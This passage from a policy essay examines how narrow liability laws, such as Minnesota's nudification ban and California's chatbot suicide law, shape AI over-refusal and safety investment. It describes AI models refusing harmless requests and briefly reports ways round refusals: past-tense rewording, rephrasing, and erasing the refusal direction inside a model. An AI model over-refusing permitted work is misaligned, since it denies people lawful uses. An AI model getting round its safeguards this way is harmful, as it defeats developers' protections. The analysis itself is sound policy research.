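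Developers also write standing instructions, often called a system prompt, which the model receives before every conversation. These are easy to change, but the model can apply them too broadly. In an early example, *XSTest* (2023), by Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, tested Meta's Llama 2 model on 250 safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, such as how to "kill" a Python process, which means to stop a computer program. The model fully refused 38 percent of the questions with Meta's original instructions in place and 14 percent without them.

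Finally, a developer can remove a feature, such as photo editing, or block it for a place or an age group. This is predictable for the company because it requires no judgment about individual requests, but affected users lose every lawful use of the feature.

| Method | What the developer can aim at | Typical mistake | Can it differ by state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Requests like those in the examples | Refusing a safe request that resembles a dangerous one | Only with separate models |
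| Classifier | Anything it can learn to score | Blocking near misses, such as a swimsuit photo | Yes |
| Standing instructions | Whatever the developer can describe in words | Applying a vague instruction too widely | Yes |
| Removing a feature | One function of the product | Losing all its lawful uses | Yes |
| Blocking by place or age | A group of users | Misjudging where or how old someone is | Yes |

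### Do refusals spread to neighboring topics?

A legislature that names one harm presumably wants AI models to refuse requests involving that harm and nothing else. Research on the inner workings of models gives some reason to doubt that training can make refusals this narrow. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) examined 13 open-weight chat models and found in each a single pattern in the model's internal calculations that largely controlled whether it refused. Erasing the pattern made the models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. If models have one general mechanism for refusing, training that strengthens it for nudity might also strengthen it for medicine or art.

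*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), by Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, complicates this by finding several patterns that can trigger refusals, some of them independent of one another, which leaves more room for a targeted refusal. Neither study tested this directly by training a model to refuse one legally risky topic and then measuring the effect on neighboring topics.

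Comparisons between models suggest a trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. For *OR-Bench* (2024), Cui, Chiang and colleagues generated 80,000 prompts that sound harmful but are meant to be harmless, and tried them on a range of commercial and open models. Models that refused more of the truly toxic prompts also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones, with a rank correlation of nearly 0.9 (1 would mean an identical order). However, this may only show that some companies are more cautious than others about everything.

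Refusal training can also fail to carry over to harmful requests that are reworded. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) put harmful requests into the past tense, asking how people *used* to do something dangerous. With 20 attempts per request, this raised the success rate against OpenAI's GPT-4o from 1 percent to 88 percent. Wording can therefore affect whether a model refuses, whether it is the word "kill" in a harmless programming question or the past tense in a dangerous one. A company that trains its model hard against one harm could make it refuse more lawful requests and still miss much of that harm.

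Over-refusal scores depend heavily on which prompts are tested. In its 2025 model reports, Anthropic said its models refused well under 1 percent of harmless requests in its own tests. OR-Bench's hardest thousand prompts, selected because strong models tended to refuse them, produced far higher refusal rates in many of the models tested. A model that rarely refuses everyday requests may still often refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, where a narrow liability rule would have most of its effect. Developers have since replaced most of these models, and the scores don't necessarily apply to their successors.

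*FalseReject* (2025) introduced 16,000 safe prompts that look toxic and found that training models on such examples reduced needless refusals without making the models less safe. *OVERT* (2025) found that image generators over-refuse across a wide range of sensitive subjects. None of these tests varied the developer's legal exposure, so they measure how accurately companies can limit refusals to harmful requests but not how a new law would change what companies do.

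### What Minnesota's law forbids

Minnesota has the closest thing to a test of that. At a hearing in February 2026, three women told legislators that a man they knew had used AI to make pornographic images of them and dozens of others. One said she missed two months of work and went into debt while she tried to recover and to find and notify the other women. The bill that followed, HF 1606, sets two conditions for nudification. The altered or generated image must show an intimate part that the original picture of an identifiable person did not show, and it must be so realistic that a reasonable person would believe the part belongs to that person.

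Much depends on what counts as an intimate part. Minnesota's law against sharing private sexual images without consent already defined the term narrowly, as the genitals, pubic area, anus and a woman's exposed nipple. HF 1606 instead uses the broader definition from the state's sexual-assault law, which also includes the groin, inner thigh, buttocks and breast. That definition makes sense for a law about touching, but when applied to images it covers much of what people leave visible at a swimming pool.

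The state does not treat this as an oversight. In its August 2026 brief, the Minnesota Attorney General's Office says the ban covers an AI-generated image that shows a fully clothed person in a Speedo, but not an image of a competitive swimmer who chooses to appear in one. On this view, the harm is showing a part of someone's body that they had not chosen to show in that picture. The office also explains how the ban applies to several other situations, but not all of them.

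| Photo edit | Does HF 1606 forbid the tool from making it? |
|---|---|
| A realistic nude of a clothed classmate | Yes |
| A clothed adult, realistically shown in a swimsuit | Yes, by the state's reading |
| A realistic nude of oneself, or of a partner who agrees | Yes; the state suggests taking a real photograph |
| A politician as a shirtless strongman | Unclear |
| Better lighting in a picture of someone already in a swimsuit | No |
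| A restored family photograph | No |

The state's brief thus supports Reason's reading that the ban covers bikini edits, so refusing one would not count as over-refusal.

The strongman image is a harder case. The state first says that such an image would be acceptable if a person made it with software like Photoshop, which suggests that an AI tool may not make it. It then says that the ban fully exempts parody, since nobody would reasonably believe a parody. But whether a convincing picture of a shirtless governor is satirical or misleading can depend on whether everyone knows he did not pose for it, and a developer cannot tell that from the image. Gizmodo's *xAI Loses Legal Battle Against Minnesota Nudification Law, War Rages on* describes one of xAI's own examples, an AI picture that turns the politicians J.B. Pritzker of Illinois and Chris Christie of New Jersey into sumo wrestlers. Few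 viewers would mistake it for news, but a cautious filter might block it for the bare skin alone.

xAI also objects that the law imposes strict liability on companies whose terms already prohibit nudification and who enforce those terms. The state's reply is that xAI clearly knows how to detect and count illegal uses of Grok and has still failed to stop them. That may be a fair criticism of xAI, but it does not supply the missing knowledge requirement. A small developer with good safeguards and one ingenious user would face the same text.

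The earlier break-even risk of about 1 in 50 million was based on the $500,000 maximum penalty and a loss of one cent per refused image. A refusal could cost more if the customer leaves. If each needless refusal carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing xAI a subscriber worth $300, the expected cost of refusing rises by three cents, and the break-even risk is still only about 1 in 12.5 million. On these assumptions, competition for customers would do little to offset the penalty.

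### What xAI restricted

When xAI sued on July 27, 2026, it said it would limit services for Minnesota users, according to MPR News (2026). It said they would no longer be able to make satirical images, restored or animated family photographs, and creative projects, among other things. The state answers that the law undisputedly allows ordinary uses such as restoring family photographs. If both statements are accurate, xAI was planning to refuse requests that the law allows.

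According to Ticong, xAI said by early September that it had disabled Grok's ability to nudify for users in Minnesota, added restrictions specific to the state, and increased moderation of their image-editing prompts by more than 10 percent. These steps are much more modest than withdrawing photo editing. The break-even calculation would have predicted a response closer to Craigslist's after FOSTA, so xAI either expected far fewer penalties than the statute allows or valued its Minnesota customers more than the example assumes.

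The 10 percent figure could mean a relative increase or a rise of ten percentage points. If xAI had been blocking 5 percent of edits, a relative increase of 10 percent would bring that to 5.5 percent, or one extra request in every 200. A rise of ten percentage points would bring it to 15 percent, or one extra request in every ten. Either way, the figure doesn't measure how many of the extra refusals blocked lawful edits.

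All of this comes from xAI, which wanted a court to block the law and so had a reason to make the restrictions sound burdensome. The state complained that the company's evidence consisted of one declaration and one policy document. xAI also had a reason to make its earlier safeguards sound strong. MPR News reported that it told the appeals court Grok already had "rigorous protections" against sexualized images of real people, which is hard to reconcile with its statement that it had to disable nudification in Minnesota. Some of the new refusals must have covered conduct that xAI's own terms already prohibited.

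Outsiders could check the claims fairly easily by sending Grok the same lawful edit requests, using pictures of consenting adults, from Minnesota and from Wisconsin, then comparing the refusals. A gap in refusals between the two states would be much better evidence than a moderation percentage.

### The case so far

Minnesota used xAI's adjustments to its tool to argue against a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped enforcement during the lawsuit. xAI had to show that it would suffer irreparable harm without the injunction. The state's lawyers argued that any financial loss was minor because the company could adjust its tool and selectively switch off the offending feature. This is a reasonable answer about xAI's losses, but it barely addresses the harm to users whose lawful requests the adjusted tool refuses, and the state argued that xAI could not bring claims on its users' behalf.

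Judge Donovan Frank refused a temporary order on July 31 and the injunction on September 4. He found that xAI had not shown irreparable harm, and that a company that feared such harm would not have waited almost three months after the governor signed the bill. He left the free-speech question open. *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (MPR News, 2026) reports that he called the constitutional issues "complex" and that the state's motion to dismiss will require him to address them. *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban* (Klasfeld, 2026) reports that the federal government took xAI's side.

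Frank then declined to suspend the law during the appeal, Miller's *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during appeal* (2026) reported on September 9. On October 2 the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, did suspend it. The one-sentence order gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). The order is not a ruling that the law is unconstitutional. It might reflect doubts about the breadth of the definition or about strict liability, or only a different view of the delay.

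The injunction creates a second chance to measure the law's effect. If xAI removed the Minnesota settings after October 2, the law was probably the reason for them. If xAI kept them, the reason would be less clear, because the company might have come to prefer the stricter settings or might fear that Minnesota could seek penalties for the intervening months if the state wins the appeal.

### Publicity and other lawsuits

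Grok had many critics before Minnesota acted. RAINN gave legislators an estimate that, after xAI added one-click photo editing, the tool made 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. Sexualized images were about 65 percent of its output. With that much abuse, a reasonably accurate filter would have wrongly blocked few legitimate images for each abusive one it stopped, although "sexualized" is a broader category than "nudified".

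A global backlash followed. In January 2026, according to Fortune, Grok's operators promised to block edits that put real people in revealing clothing wherever such edits are illegal. Publicity therefore produced the policy of location-based blocking seven months before HF 1606 took effect, and Minnesota's law then added a place where the policy applied. A worldwide scandal cannot by itself explain a restriction that applies in one state but not in its neighbors, so the Minnesota settings are better evidence of a legal effect than any change xAI made worldwide.

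The company was also under pressure from general liability. Five children have brought a class action over images that Grok allegedly made from their photographs, two Arkansas families have sued over pictures of their daughters, and a British member of parliament has sued over fake images of her. According to the state's brief, SpaceX, xAI's parent company, has set aside more than half a billion dollars for possible losses from these and other claims. xAI says it suspended 52,222 accounts and sent 73,604 reports to the national clearinghouse for missing and exploited children in 2026. Those figures cover child abuse material, which has long been a crime, so Minnesota's statute deserves little credit for them.

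### Chatbots and crisis lines

In conversations about suicide, a wrong answer from a chatbot is a greater worry than no answer. Under California's SB 243, which took effect on January 1, 2026, an operator may offer a companion chatbot only if it maintains a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include a notice that refers users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts, and the operator must publish the protocol on its website. Starting in July 2027, the operator must also report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many such referrals it made.

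Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide* discusses Miers and Yeh's prediction that companies will have their chatbots recite the 988 number at any hint of distress or end the conversation. It adds that even clinicians often cannot tell who is in danger, since about half of people who die by suicide denied suicidal intent to their doctors in the weeks or month before their death.

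The statute requires neither response. An operator can show the crisis number and let the chatbot keep talking, and could even have it ask whether the user has called before and what happened. But the statute also requires operators to prevent "content" about suicide, which a nervous lawyer might read as covering any frank discussion of the subject. Techdirt also describes a New York bill that would ban chatbots from discussions "suited for licensed professionals." A company could hardly comply by adding a phone number, because the bill would prohibit the conversation itself.

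Showing the hotline number costs an operator almost nothing, whereas omitting it might cost $1,000 or more in damages. Operators therefore have a strong incentive to refer too many people. Over-refusal scores would not capture this, because a chatbot that answers every mention of a bad day with a hotline number has not refused.

Developers were changing their models before SB 243 took effect. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that it had worked with more than 170 clinicians on ChatGPT's handling of distress. It reported that its updated model gave 52 percent fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. The company had also widened access to crisis hotlines. But the Raine family had sued OpenAI under general law that August, and the case had drawn enormous attention, so SB 243 can explain at most part of the change. OpenAI's figure measures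 agreement with clinicians' views of a good answer, so it doesn't show whether ChatGPT now makes more referrals.

Without pressure from a suicide statute, companies had also made different choices about what to answer. McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2025) put 30 questions about suicide to ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini, 100 times each. Clinicians had rated the questions by how risky a direct answer would be. ChatGPT and Claude always answered the questions in the lowest risk group and never directly answered those in the highest. Gemini often declined even basic questions about suicide statistics. Under the same law, a student writing a public health essay would have met over-refusal from Gemini but not from ChatGPT or Claude.

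The reports due in 2027 will include the number of referrals in the first year of SB 243, but companies did not have to report that number for earlier years. A large number might mean that chatbots reached many people in danger, or that they often interrupted people who were safe.

The effect of a referral seems to depend on how the chatbot makes it. In a 2019 randomized trial, Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock studied people in apparent crisis on an online peer-support platform. Some received a list of crisis services. Others also had a short exchange about what might stop them from using one, which included answers to common fears. The second group was 23 percent more likely to report using a crisis service afterwards.

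This supports one part of Miers and Yeh's argument, since a bare phone number was less effective than a number with some conversation around it. The trial did not show that the bare number made anyone worse, because it had no group that received nothing. It also measured self-reported use of crisis services, not suicide attempts.

Techdirt cites a study in which 13 percent of people aged 12 to 21 had used chatbots for mental health advice, and more than 92 percent of those users called the advice helpful. If that is right, many young people would lose something they value when chatbots cut these conversations short. But advice can seem helpful without making anyone safer, and users might also call a chatbot helpful if it agreed with everything they said. Measuring the effect of SB 243 on safety would require following users after the conversation ends, which raises privacy problems.

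### Closing a whole category

Character.AI, whose app is at the center of the *Garcia* case, went much further than SB 243 requires. On October 29, 2025, it announced it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by November 25, first limiting them to two hours a day. Those users could still make videos and stories with its characters. The ban covered homework help, jokes and role-play as well as conversations about self-harm.

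California's law permits minors to use companion chatbots if the operator tells them they are talking to AI, reminds them to take breaks and takes steps against sexual content. The GUARD Act was not yet law, since Hawley had introduced it only the day before. So no statute in force explains Character.AI's closure. The company cited questions from regulators and recent news reports, and it was also defending wrongful-death suits under general law. This matters for proposals to impose a general duty, because broad liability and bad publicity can apparently close a category as thoroughly as a narrow rule closed Craigslist's personals.

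The company said minors made up less than 10 percent of its users, which probably made the decision easier. Excluding minors also required it to estimate users' ages. Wrong estimates can lock adults out until they prove their age, and can let teenagers continue the conversations the policy was supposed to end.

In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error whenever it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had helped expose a bribery scandal. He had threatened to sue OpenAI for defamation in 2023 after ChatGPT falsely said he had gone to prison over the scandal. Another was Jonathan Turley, a law professor whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to a sexual harassment allegation.

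A block on a name can match the letters exactly, but it cannot distinguish a libel from a true statement, or one person from another with the same name. The false claim about Hood took up a sentence or two, but the block removed every sentence about him, including the true account of what he had done. Anyone could also have disrupted ChatGPT's reading of a web page by putting a blocked name on it.

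OpenAI never published a full explanation of the list, so its connection with defamation complaints is inferred from the people on it. That connection does not fit every name. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged David Mayer, the most widely discussed name, by mistake. The company may also have overestimated its legal risk. In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in a defamation suit by Mark Walters, a radio host about whom ChatGPT had invented an embezzlement claim. As with FOSTA, a company took precautions while the law was uncertain, and a more favorable reading came later.

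### Is a refusal easier to fix than a deletion?

A social network that is unsure whether a post is legal can mostly only keep it or remove it. An AI developer has more choices because its own model writes the answer. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI describes training GPT-5 to give the most helpful answer that stays within its safety rules, instead of first deciding whether to refuse. The model might answer a question about fireworks by explaining the chemistry without giving quantities. Grok could similarly brighten a beach photo without changing the clothing. Over-refusal should therefore do less harm than over-removal, at least when the acceptable part of the request is what the user wants.

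Rewriting can make an answer about suicide or sexual health vaguer, though, and the user may never learn that the model could have said more. After a refusal, the user at least knows to try another tool. Over-refusal rates can therefore fall while answers become less useful.

A refusal also leaves less evidence than a deletion. When a platform deletes a post, its author usually has a copy and can complain, and researchers have used Lumen's archive of copyright notices to check for mistakes years later. When a model refuses to make an image, there is no image to examine, and although the company may have a log of the request, the public does not. Most users also have no procedure like a counter-notice. In practice, they can rephrase the request, which takes seconds and often works, for harmful requests as well as lawful ones.

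AI is easier to study than a social network in another way. Researchers can send a chatbot the same lawful request a thousand times, then change one word and repeat the test, but they cannot observe how Germany's internet would have developed without NetzDG. They can run the test from two states on the same day and again after a law takes effect. Comparing the states would hold publicity and company policy roughly constant, because users in both have read the same headlines and use the same company's product. The comparison would miss any restriction that a company applied nationwide to avoid running two versions, so it could underestimate the law's effect. It would also miss requests that people no longer bother to make.

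xAI is an unusual company from which to generalize. It marketed a "spicy" mode and let users make images that many of its competitors would not. Another developer whose image tool already refused to put strangers in swimsuits would have had little to change on August 1, and a comparison between states would record almost no effect from Minnesota's law. Its users might still face more refusals than Grok's.

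## Does liability for one harm draw safety work away from others?

The engineers who gave Grok its Minnesota settings could have spent that time on another danger, such as bad medical advice. But they might equally have spent it on a new product, in which case the law cost xAI some money without reducing anyone's protection from other dangers.

### A company with two harms to prevent

The usual theory of how a narrow rule could draw effort away from preventing other harms comes from the economics of pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, asked why so many employers pay fixed wages even when they could measure and reward some of an employee's output. They answered that most jobs involve several tasks, and a strong reward for the measurable one draws effort from the rest. A teacher whose salary depends on test scores may neglect students' curiosity and creative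 thinking, which the tests don't measure.

A simple version of the model puts a legislature in the employer's place and an AI company in the employee's. Let *e*₁ be the company's effort against the harm that a narrow rule names, such as fake nudes, and *e*₂ its effort against some other harm. Each unit of effort spares the company lawsuits, penalties and bad publicity worth *b*₁ or *b*₂. Its net gain is

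*b*₁*e*₁ + *b*₂*e*₂ − ½(*e*₁² + *e*₂²) − *g**e*₁*e*₂.

The squared terms make each further unit of effort cost more than the last. The number *g*, between −1 and 1, describes how work on one harm changes the cost of work on the other. If *g* is positive, work on one raises the cost of work on the other, for instance because both need the same few experts. If *g* is negative, the two share tools, and progress on one lowers the cost of work on the other.

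The company increases each effort until the next unit costs as much as it brings in, so *b*₁ = *e*₁ + *g**e*₂ and *b*₂ = *e*₂ + *g**e*₁. Solving these two equations gives

*e*₁ = (*b*₁ − *g**b*₂) / (1 − *g*²) and *e*₂ = (*b*₂ − *g**b*₁) / (1 − *g*²).

The table compares a narrow rule, which raises only *b*₁, with a broad rule, which spreads the same increase over both harms. Each cell lists *e*₁, then *e*₂.

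| | Tasks compete (*g* = 0.5) | Tasks share tools (*g* = −0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| No new rule (*b*₁ = 1, *b*₂ = 1) | 0.67 and 0.67 | 2 and 2 |
| Narrow rule (*b*₁ = 1.5, *b*₂ = 1) | 1.33 and 0.33 | 2.67 and 2.33 |
| Broad rule (*b*₁ = 1.25, *b*₂ = 1.25) | 0.83 and 0.83 | 2.5 and 2.5 |

When the tasks compete, the narrow rule doubles the effort against the named harm and halves the effort against the other. When the tasks share tools, both efforts rise. Total effort is (*b*₁ + *b*₂) / (1 + *g*), which depends on the two rewards only through their sum. In this model, the narrow and broad rules therefore produce the same amount of safety work but divide it differently between the two harms.

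Losing half the effort against the second harm may still be a good bargain. Let *w* be the public value of a unit of *e*₂ compared with a unit of *e*₁. For every unit that the company adds against the named harm, it withdraws *g* units from the other, so the public loses if

*gw* > 1.

With *g* at 0.5, the public loses only if work on the neglected harm is more than twice as valuable as work on the harm covered by liability. That is unlikely if a legislature begins with the gravest harm, but more likely if it begins with the most publicized one. The danger is greater if a company gives its safety team a fixed budget, because every hour spent on one harm is taken from the other. In that case, the public loses whenever *w* exceeds 1.

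### What AI safety teams share

Nobody seems to have estimated *g* for an AI company, so the best available evidence is the safety work itself. Some of it clearly protects against several harms. Anthropic's classifiers against chemical weapons learn from examples that a model generates from a written list of rules. Engineers can adapt such a classifier to another danger by rewriting the list and reusing most of the rest. Systems for logging suspicious requests and suspending accounts can also be reused for other dangers.

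Hash matching, which recognizes a known picture by a digital fingerprint, is another shared tool. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse for reports of online child abuse, offers companies a list of more than 12.1 million fingerprints of abuse images. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, 78 companies use it. NCMEC's Take It Down service, which shares its name with the federal act, fingerprints nude pictures of minors at their request. A company that has installed the software for the abuse-image list can check Take It Down's fingerprints with little extra work.

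In the best example from a chatbot, a lawsuit about one harm, suicide, was followed by protections against several. In September 2025, the month after the Raine family sued under general law, OpenAI launched parental controls for ChatGPT. These alert parents to signs of acute distress, but they also reduce graphic content, viral challenges, sexual or violent role-play and extreme beauty ideals on a linked teenager's account. OpenAI may have planned this already, but once it had a way to identify teenagers' accounts, it could use that against several dangers at once.

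Expertise is harder to share, because a psychiatrist who judges a chatbot's answers about suicide can't also judge its answers about nerve agents. The company can hire a chemist as well, so this matters mainly when money or time is short. Minnesota's law took effect about three months after the governor signed it, which left companies too little time to recruit and train a new team. The same rule could therefore draw staff away from work on other harms at first, then make those harms cheaper to prevent once the tools exist.

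Computing power is scarce too, but safety teams may lose more of it to products than to each other. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on the control of very advanced AI. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team never received it and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests, though no narrow liability rule was responsible. When product teams hold most of the resources, a company can comply with a new rule by taking resources from them rather than from other safety work. Whether it does so depends more on its managers than on the statute.

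### When one company leaves the work to another

Safety work can also move between companies, because many chatbots run on a model that another company built. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model how a developer makes a general-purpose system and a specialist adapts it for customers. They find that a weak safety requirement on the specialist alone can make the final product less safe.

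In the simplest version, the product's revenue equals its level of safety, and the two companies split it evenly. Each pays the square of the amount of safety it adds:

1. With no rule, the developer adds 0.25 and the specialist adds another 0.25, for a total of 0.5. Each earns 0.1875.
2. A law now requires the specialist's product to reach 0.49, slightly less than it already provides.
3. The developer adds nothing, because the specialist must make up the difference or leave the market.
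4. The specialist supplies all 0.49 at a cost of 0.24, which leaves it a profit of only about 0.005. The developer's profit rises to 0.245.

Safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49. That loss is tiny, but with an even revenue split, any requirement between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety, by about a quarter at worst. In the published example, the two companies also renegotiate the split, leaving the developer with about 88 percent of the revenue, and safety still falls to 0.49.

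A requirement of 0.5 or more cannot backfire in this way. If the law also applies to the developer, both companies can gain. Requiring 0.5 from the developer and 1 from the finished product doubles the product's safety and raises each company's profit to 0.25. Neither company would do this much on its own, because each would earn more by leaving the cost to the other.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies a similar supply chain, in which several competing firms build on one provider's model, and does not find this effect. A requirement stricter than the safety level the firms already choose makes them invest more, and never makes the provider invest less. A weaker requirement changes nothing.

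Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues simplifying costs and not modeling competition and bargaining directly. Judging by the formulas, the costs seem to explain most of it. In Laufer and colleagues' model, an unregulated specialist adds 0.25 to safety whatever it receives. A developer that skimps on safety therefore ends up with a less safe product and less revenue, unless the law forces the specialist to fill the gap. In Tsoy's model, safety comes from training data. Each further example costs the same but prevents fewer accidents than the last, so firms buy data until they reach a fixed target. They fill any gap the provider leaves, with or without a law, so a weak law gives the provider no new opportunity to skimp.

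The timing of the bargain also matters. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the two companies agree on how to split the revenue before either invests, whereas in Tsoy's, the provider invests first and then negotiates a fee, which is higher if its work has saved the firms money.

Tsoy's assumption fits a large bank that can afford to retrain or filter a model until the bank is satisfied. A small companion-chatbot company may be unable to correct a flaw deep in a model it rents, which would make the company more like Laufer and colleagues' specialist. The duties in California's SB 243, including its crisis protocol, fall on the chatbot's operator. If the operator rents its model, the supplier could leave that work to the operator, though there is no evidence yet of a supplier doing so.

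Tsoy also considers what happens if the provider itself becomes liable for accidents. Liability gives the provider more reason to prevent them, but it also makes the product less profitable, which justifies less investment in its safety. Suppose the new liability raises the cost of preventable accidents by 20 percent. If it also cuts the product's margin by 10 percent, the incentive to invest rises by 8 percent, since 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08. If it cuts the margin by 25 percent, the incentive falls by 10 percent.

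The second result is more likely when much of the liability is for accidents that no amount of safety work would prevent. Minnesota's strict liability for harm caused by one ingenious user would be an example. A defense for companies that had reasonable safeguards would remove some of that cost and preserve their reason to invest in safety.

Neither model tests whether harms compete for attention. Laufer and colleagues combine all harms into one measure of safety. Tsoy's extension to several harms gives each a separate cost, which sets *g* at zero by assumption. But combining that extension with the one on liability shows a second way harms can affect each other. If unavoidable liability for fake nudes makes an image generator less profitable, the company has less reason to invest in preventing the generator's other harms, even if it moves no engineers between teams. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic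 risks, so the result does not extend to them.

### Laws that make a harm dangerous to test for

A law can also hinder safety work on the harm it names. Laws against child sexual abuse material are the clearest case. They are older and much stricter than the AI rules of 2025 and 2026, but they also single out one harm. To learn whether an image generator will produce such material, a tester has to try to make it do so, and a tester who succeeds has created and possesses an illegal image.

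American law offers little protection to people who test whether AI models can generate abuse material. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026) argues that developers, researchers and company representatives could face legal risk for providing a model that generates it. According to Traverse Legal's *Is AI-Generated CSAM Illegal?*, a federal statute covers obscene computer-generated images even if no real child exists. Arkansas has exempted adversarial testing from its possession law, but Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* notes that a state cannot exempt anyone from federal law. The Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn told Tech Policy Press that testers are working "with one hand tied behind their backs," while people who misuse the models face no such restraint.

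Companies have partial substitutes. They can check whether a filter blocks a request without letting the model draw anything, though this doesn't show what the model would draw for someone who got past the filter. They can test separately whether the model produces adult pornography and ordinary pictures of children, and assume that a model that can produce both could combine them. They can also remove abuse images from the training data, but Tech Policy Press notes that this may not be enough. The industry's own guide, Tech Coalition's *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI*, recommends tests that imitate how offenders behave while staying within the law, but for this harm a tester often can't do both.

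Britain has chosen to authorize the tests. The government's memorandum, published by UK Parliament, says developers could not tell when their safeguards failed or whether an intervention had worked. The government's solution lets ministers make regulations that create defenses for testers they approve. Its announcement, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, names AI developers and the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes abuse images, as possible testers. The announcement also says that reports of AI-generated abuse material to the foundation rose from 199 in 2024 to 426 in 2025. The defense would also cover tests for extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent, according to a letter from the Home Office minister, Hanson (2025), in *Crime and Policing Bill*. The minister then presented the defense to the House of Lords as part of a wider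 set of safeguards (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025).

Wiggin's *Intimate Image Abuse and AI Chatbots* confirms that the bill has since become law. But its passage did not immediately make testing safe, because approved testers depend on the regulations. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also makes it an offense, punishable by up to five years in prison, to make, possess or supply a tool made or adapted to create abuse images. That offense was not in force when the bill became law. It includes a defense for people working to prevent or investigate crime, but the defense does not cover the older offenses of making or possessing the images themselves.

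American proposals are narrower. The *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025*, a Senate bill, would limit civil liability for companies that follow a federal framework for finding abuse material in their training data, according to congress.wiki. It would not protect people who test finished models, and the site lists no progress since Senator John Cornyn introduced the bill in July 2025. OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* asks states for a "good-faith" safe harbor for work to prevent abuse material. A state safe harbor would have the same weakness as Arkansas's exemption, which is why Pfefferkorn wants a narrowly written federal one.

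A federal safe harbor would also be risky, because an offender could pose as a tester and every successful test creates another illegal image. Britain reduces that risk by approving named testers, but this excludes independent researchers without a minister's approval. In the two-task model, these laws give companies a strong reason to prevent the named harm but make an essential part of that work illegal. A higher penalty would raise *b*₁ without making that part legal.

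### A million reports that investigators could not use

Reporting duties can produce a different kind of waste. US companies must report child sexual abuse material to NCMEC when they become aware of it. Under the REPORT Act of 2024, a large company that knowingly fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 for a first offense, but the law sets no comparable penalty for sending too many reports. The Take It Down Act has a similar imbalance.

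Reports connected with AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025, according to NCMEC. About 1.1 million of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had scanned public web images before training its models. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* says those reports contained no actionable information. Amazon, which helps fund NCMEC and has a seat on its board, said it had warned NCMEC of this when it set up the reporting channel in 2024, according to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*.

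Most of Amazon's reports were also wrong. Amazon later reviewed 1,098,047 of them and found that 99.6 percent were false positives. It retracted those and confirmed the other 4,376. The scan did remove those 4,376 abuse images from the training data, along with about 250 harmless images for each one.

More than 182,000 of the remaining reports involved offenders who possessed, generated or tried to generate AI abuse material, nearly three times the total number of AI-related reports in 2024. Some of that growth may reflect better detection or different labeling.

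NCMEC's reporting form had a single checkbox for generative AI, which a company could tick for a newly generated image or for an old photograph in its training data. According to a letter published by Stanford CIS, a center for internet law, the checkbox caused months of public misunderstanding. In the first half of 2025, nearly 80 percent of reports with the box ticked involved no AI-generated abuse material, according to Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data*. Legislators who read the headlines could easily have concluded that such material was by far the fastest-growing harm from AI and set their priorities accordingly.

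This episode is weak evidence that narrow rules draw effort away from preventing other harms. The law required Amazon to report what it found but not to scan, so Amazon chose to scan even though doing so created a duty to report. Nobody has published how many hours Amazon or NCMEC spent on the false reports, or what their staff would have done instead. The problem also proved fixable without new legislation. NCMEC named 12 companies, including Amazon's AI division, Character Technologies and xAI, whose reports mostly lacked enough information to tell where an offense had occurred. By early 2026, NCMEC saw significant improvements from Amazon and xAI.

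The REPORT Act also added child sex trafficking and online enticement to the crimes that companies must report. Trafficking reports rose by 323 percent in 2025 and enticement reports by 158 percent. NCMEC credits the law with exposing trafficking that companies had not reported before. The law therefore had a large effect on reporting of these crimes, but NCMEC has no corresponding figures for harms that companies need not report, such as fraud.

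### Evidence from medicine

Doctors provide the most direct test of whether rewarding some tasks damages others. In 2004, Britain's National Health Service began to pay family doctors for meeting quality targets. *Effect of Financial Incentives on Incentivised and Non-Incentivised Clinical Activities* (Doran et al., 2011) followed 23 activities that earned payments and 19 that did not, at 148 English practices. Care that earned payments improved faster at first. By the third year, care that earned none was significantly worse than earlier trends had predicted, though the shortfall was small. The model predicts this pattern when *g* is positive. However, the scheme paid bonuses instead of imposing liability, and a doctor's working day is harder to extend than an AI company's budget.

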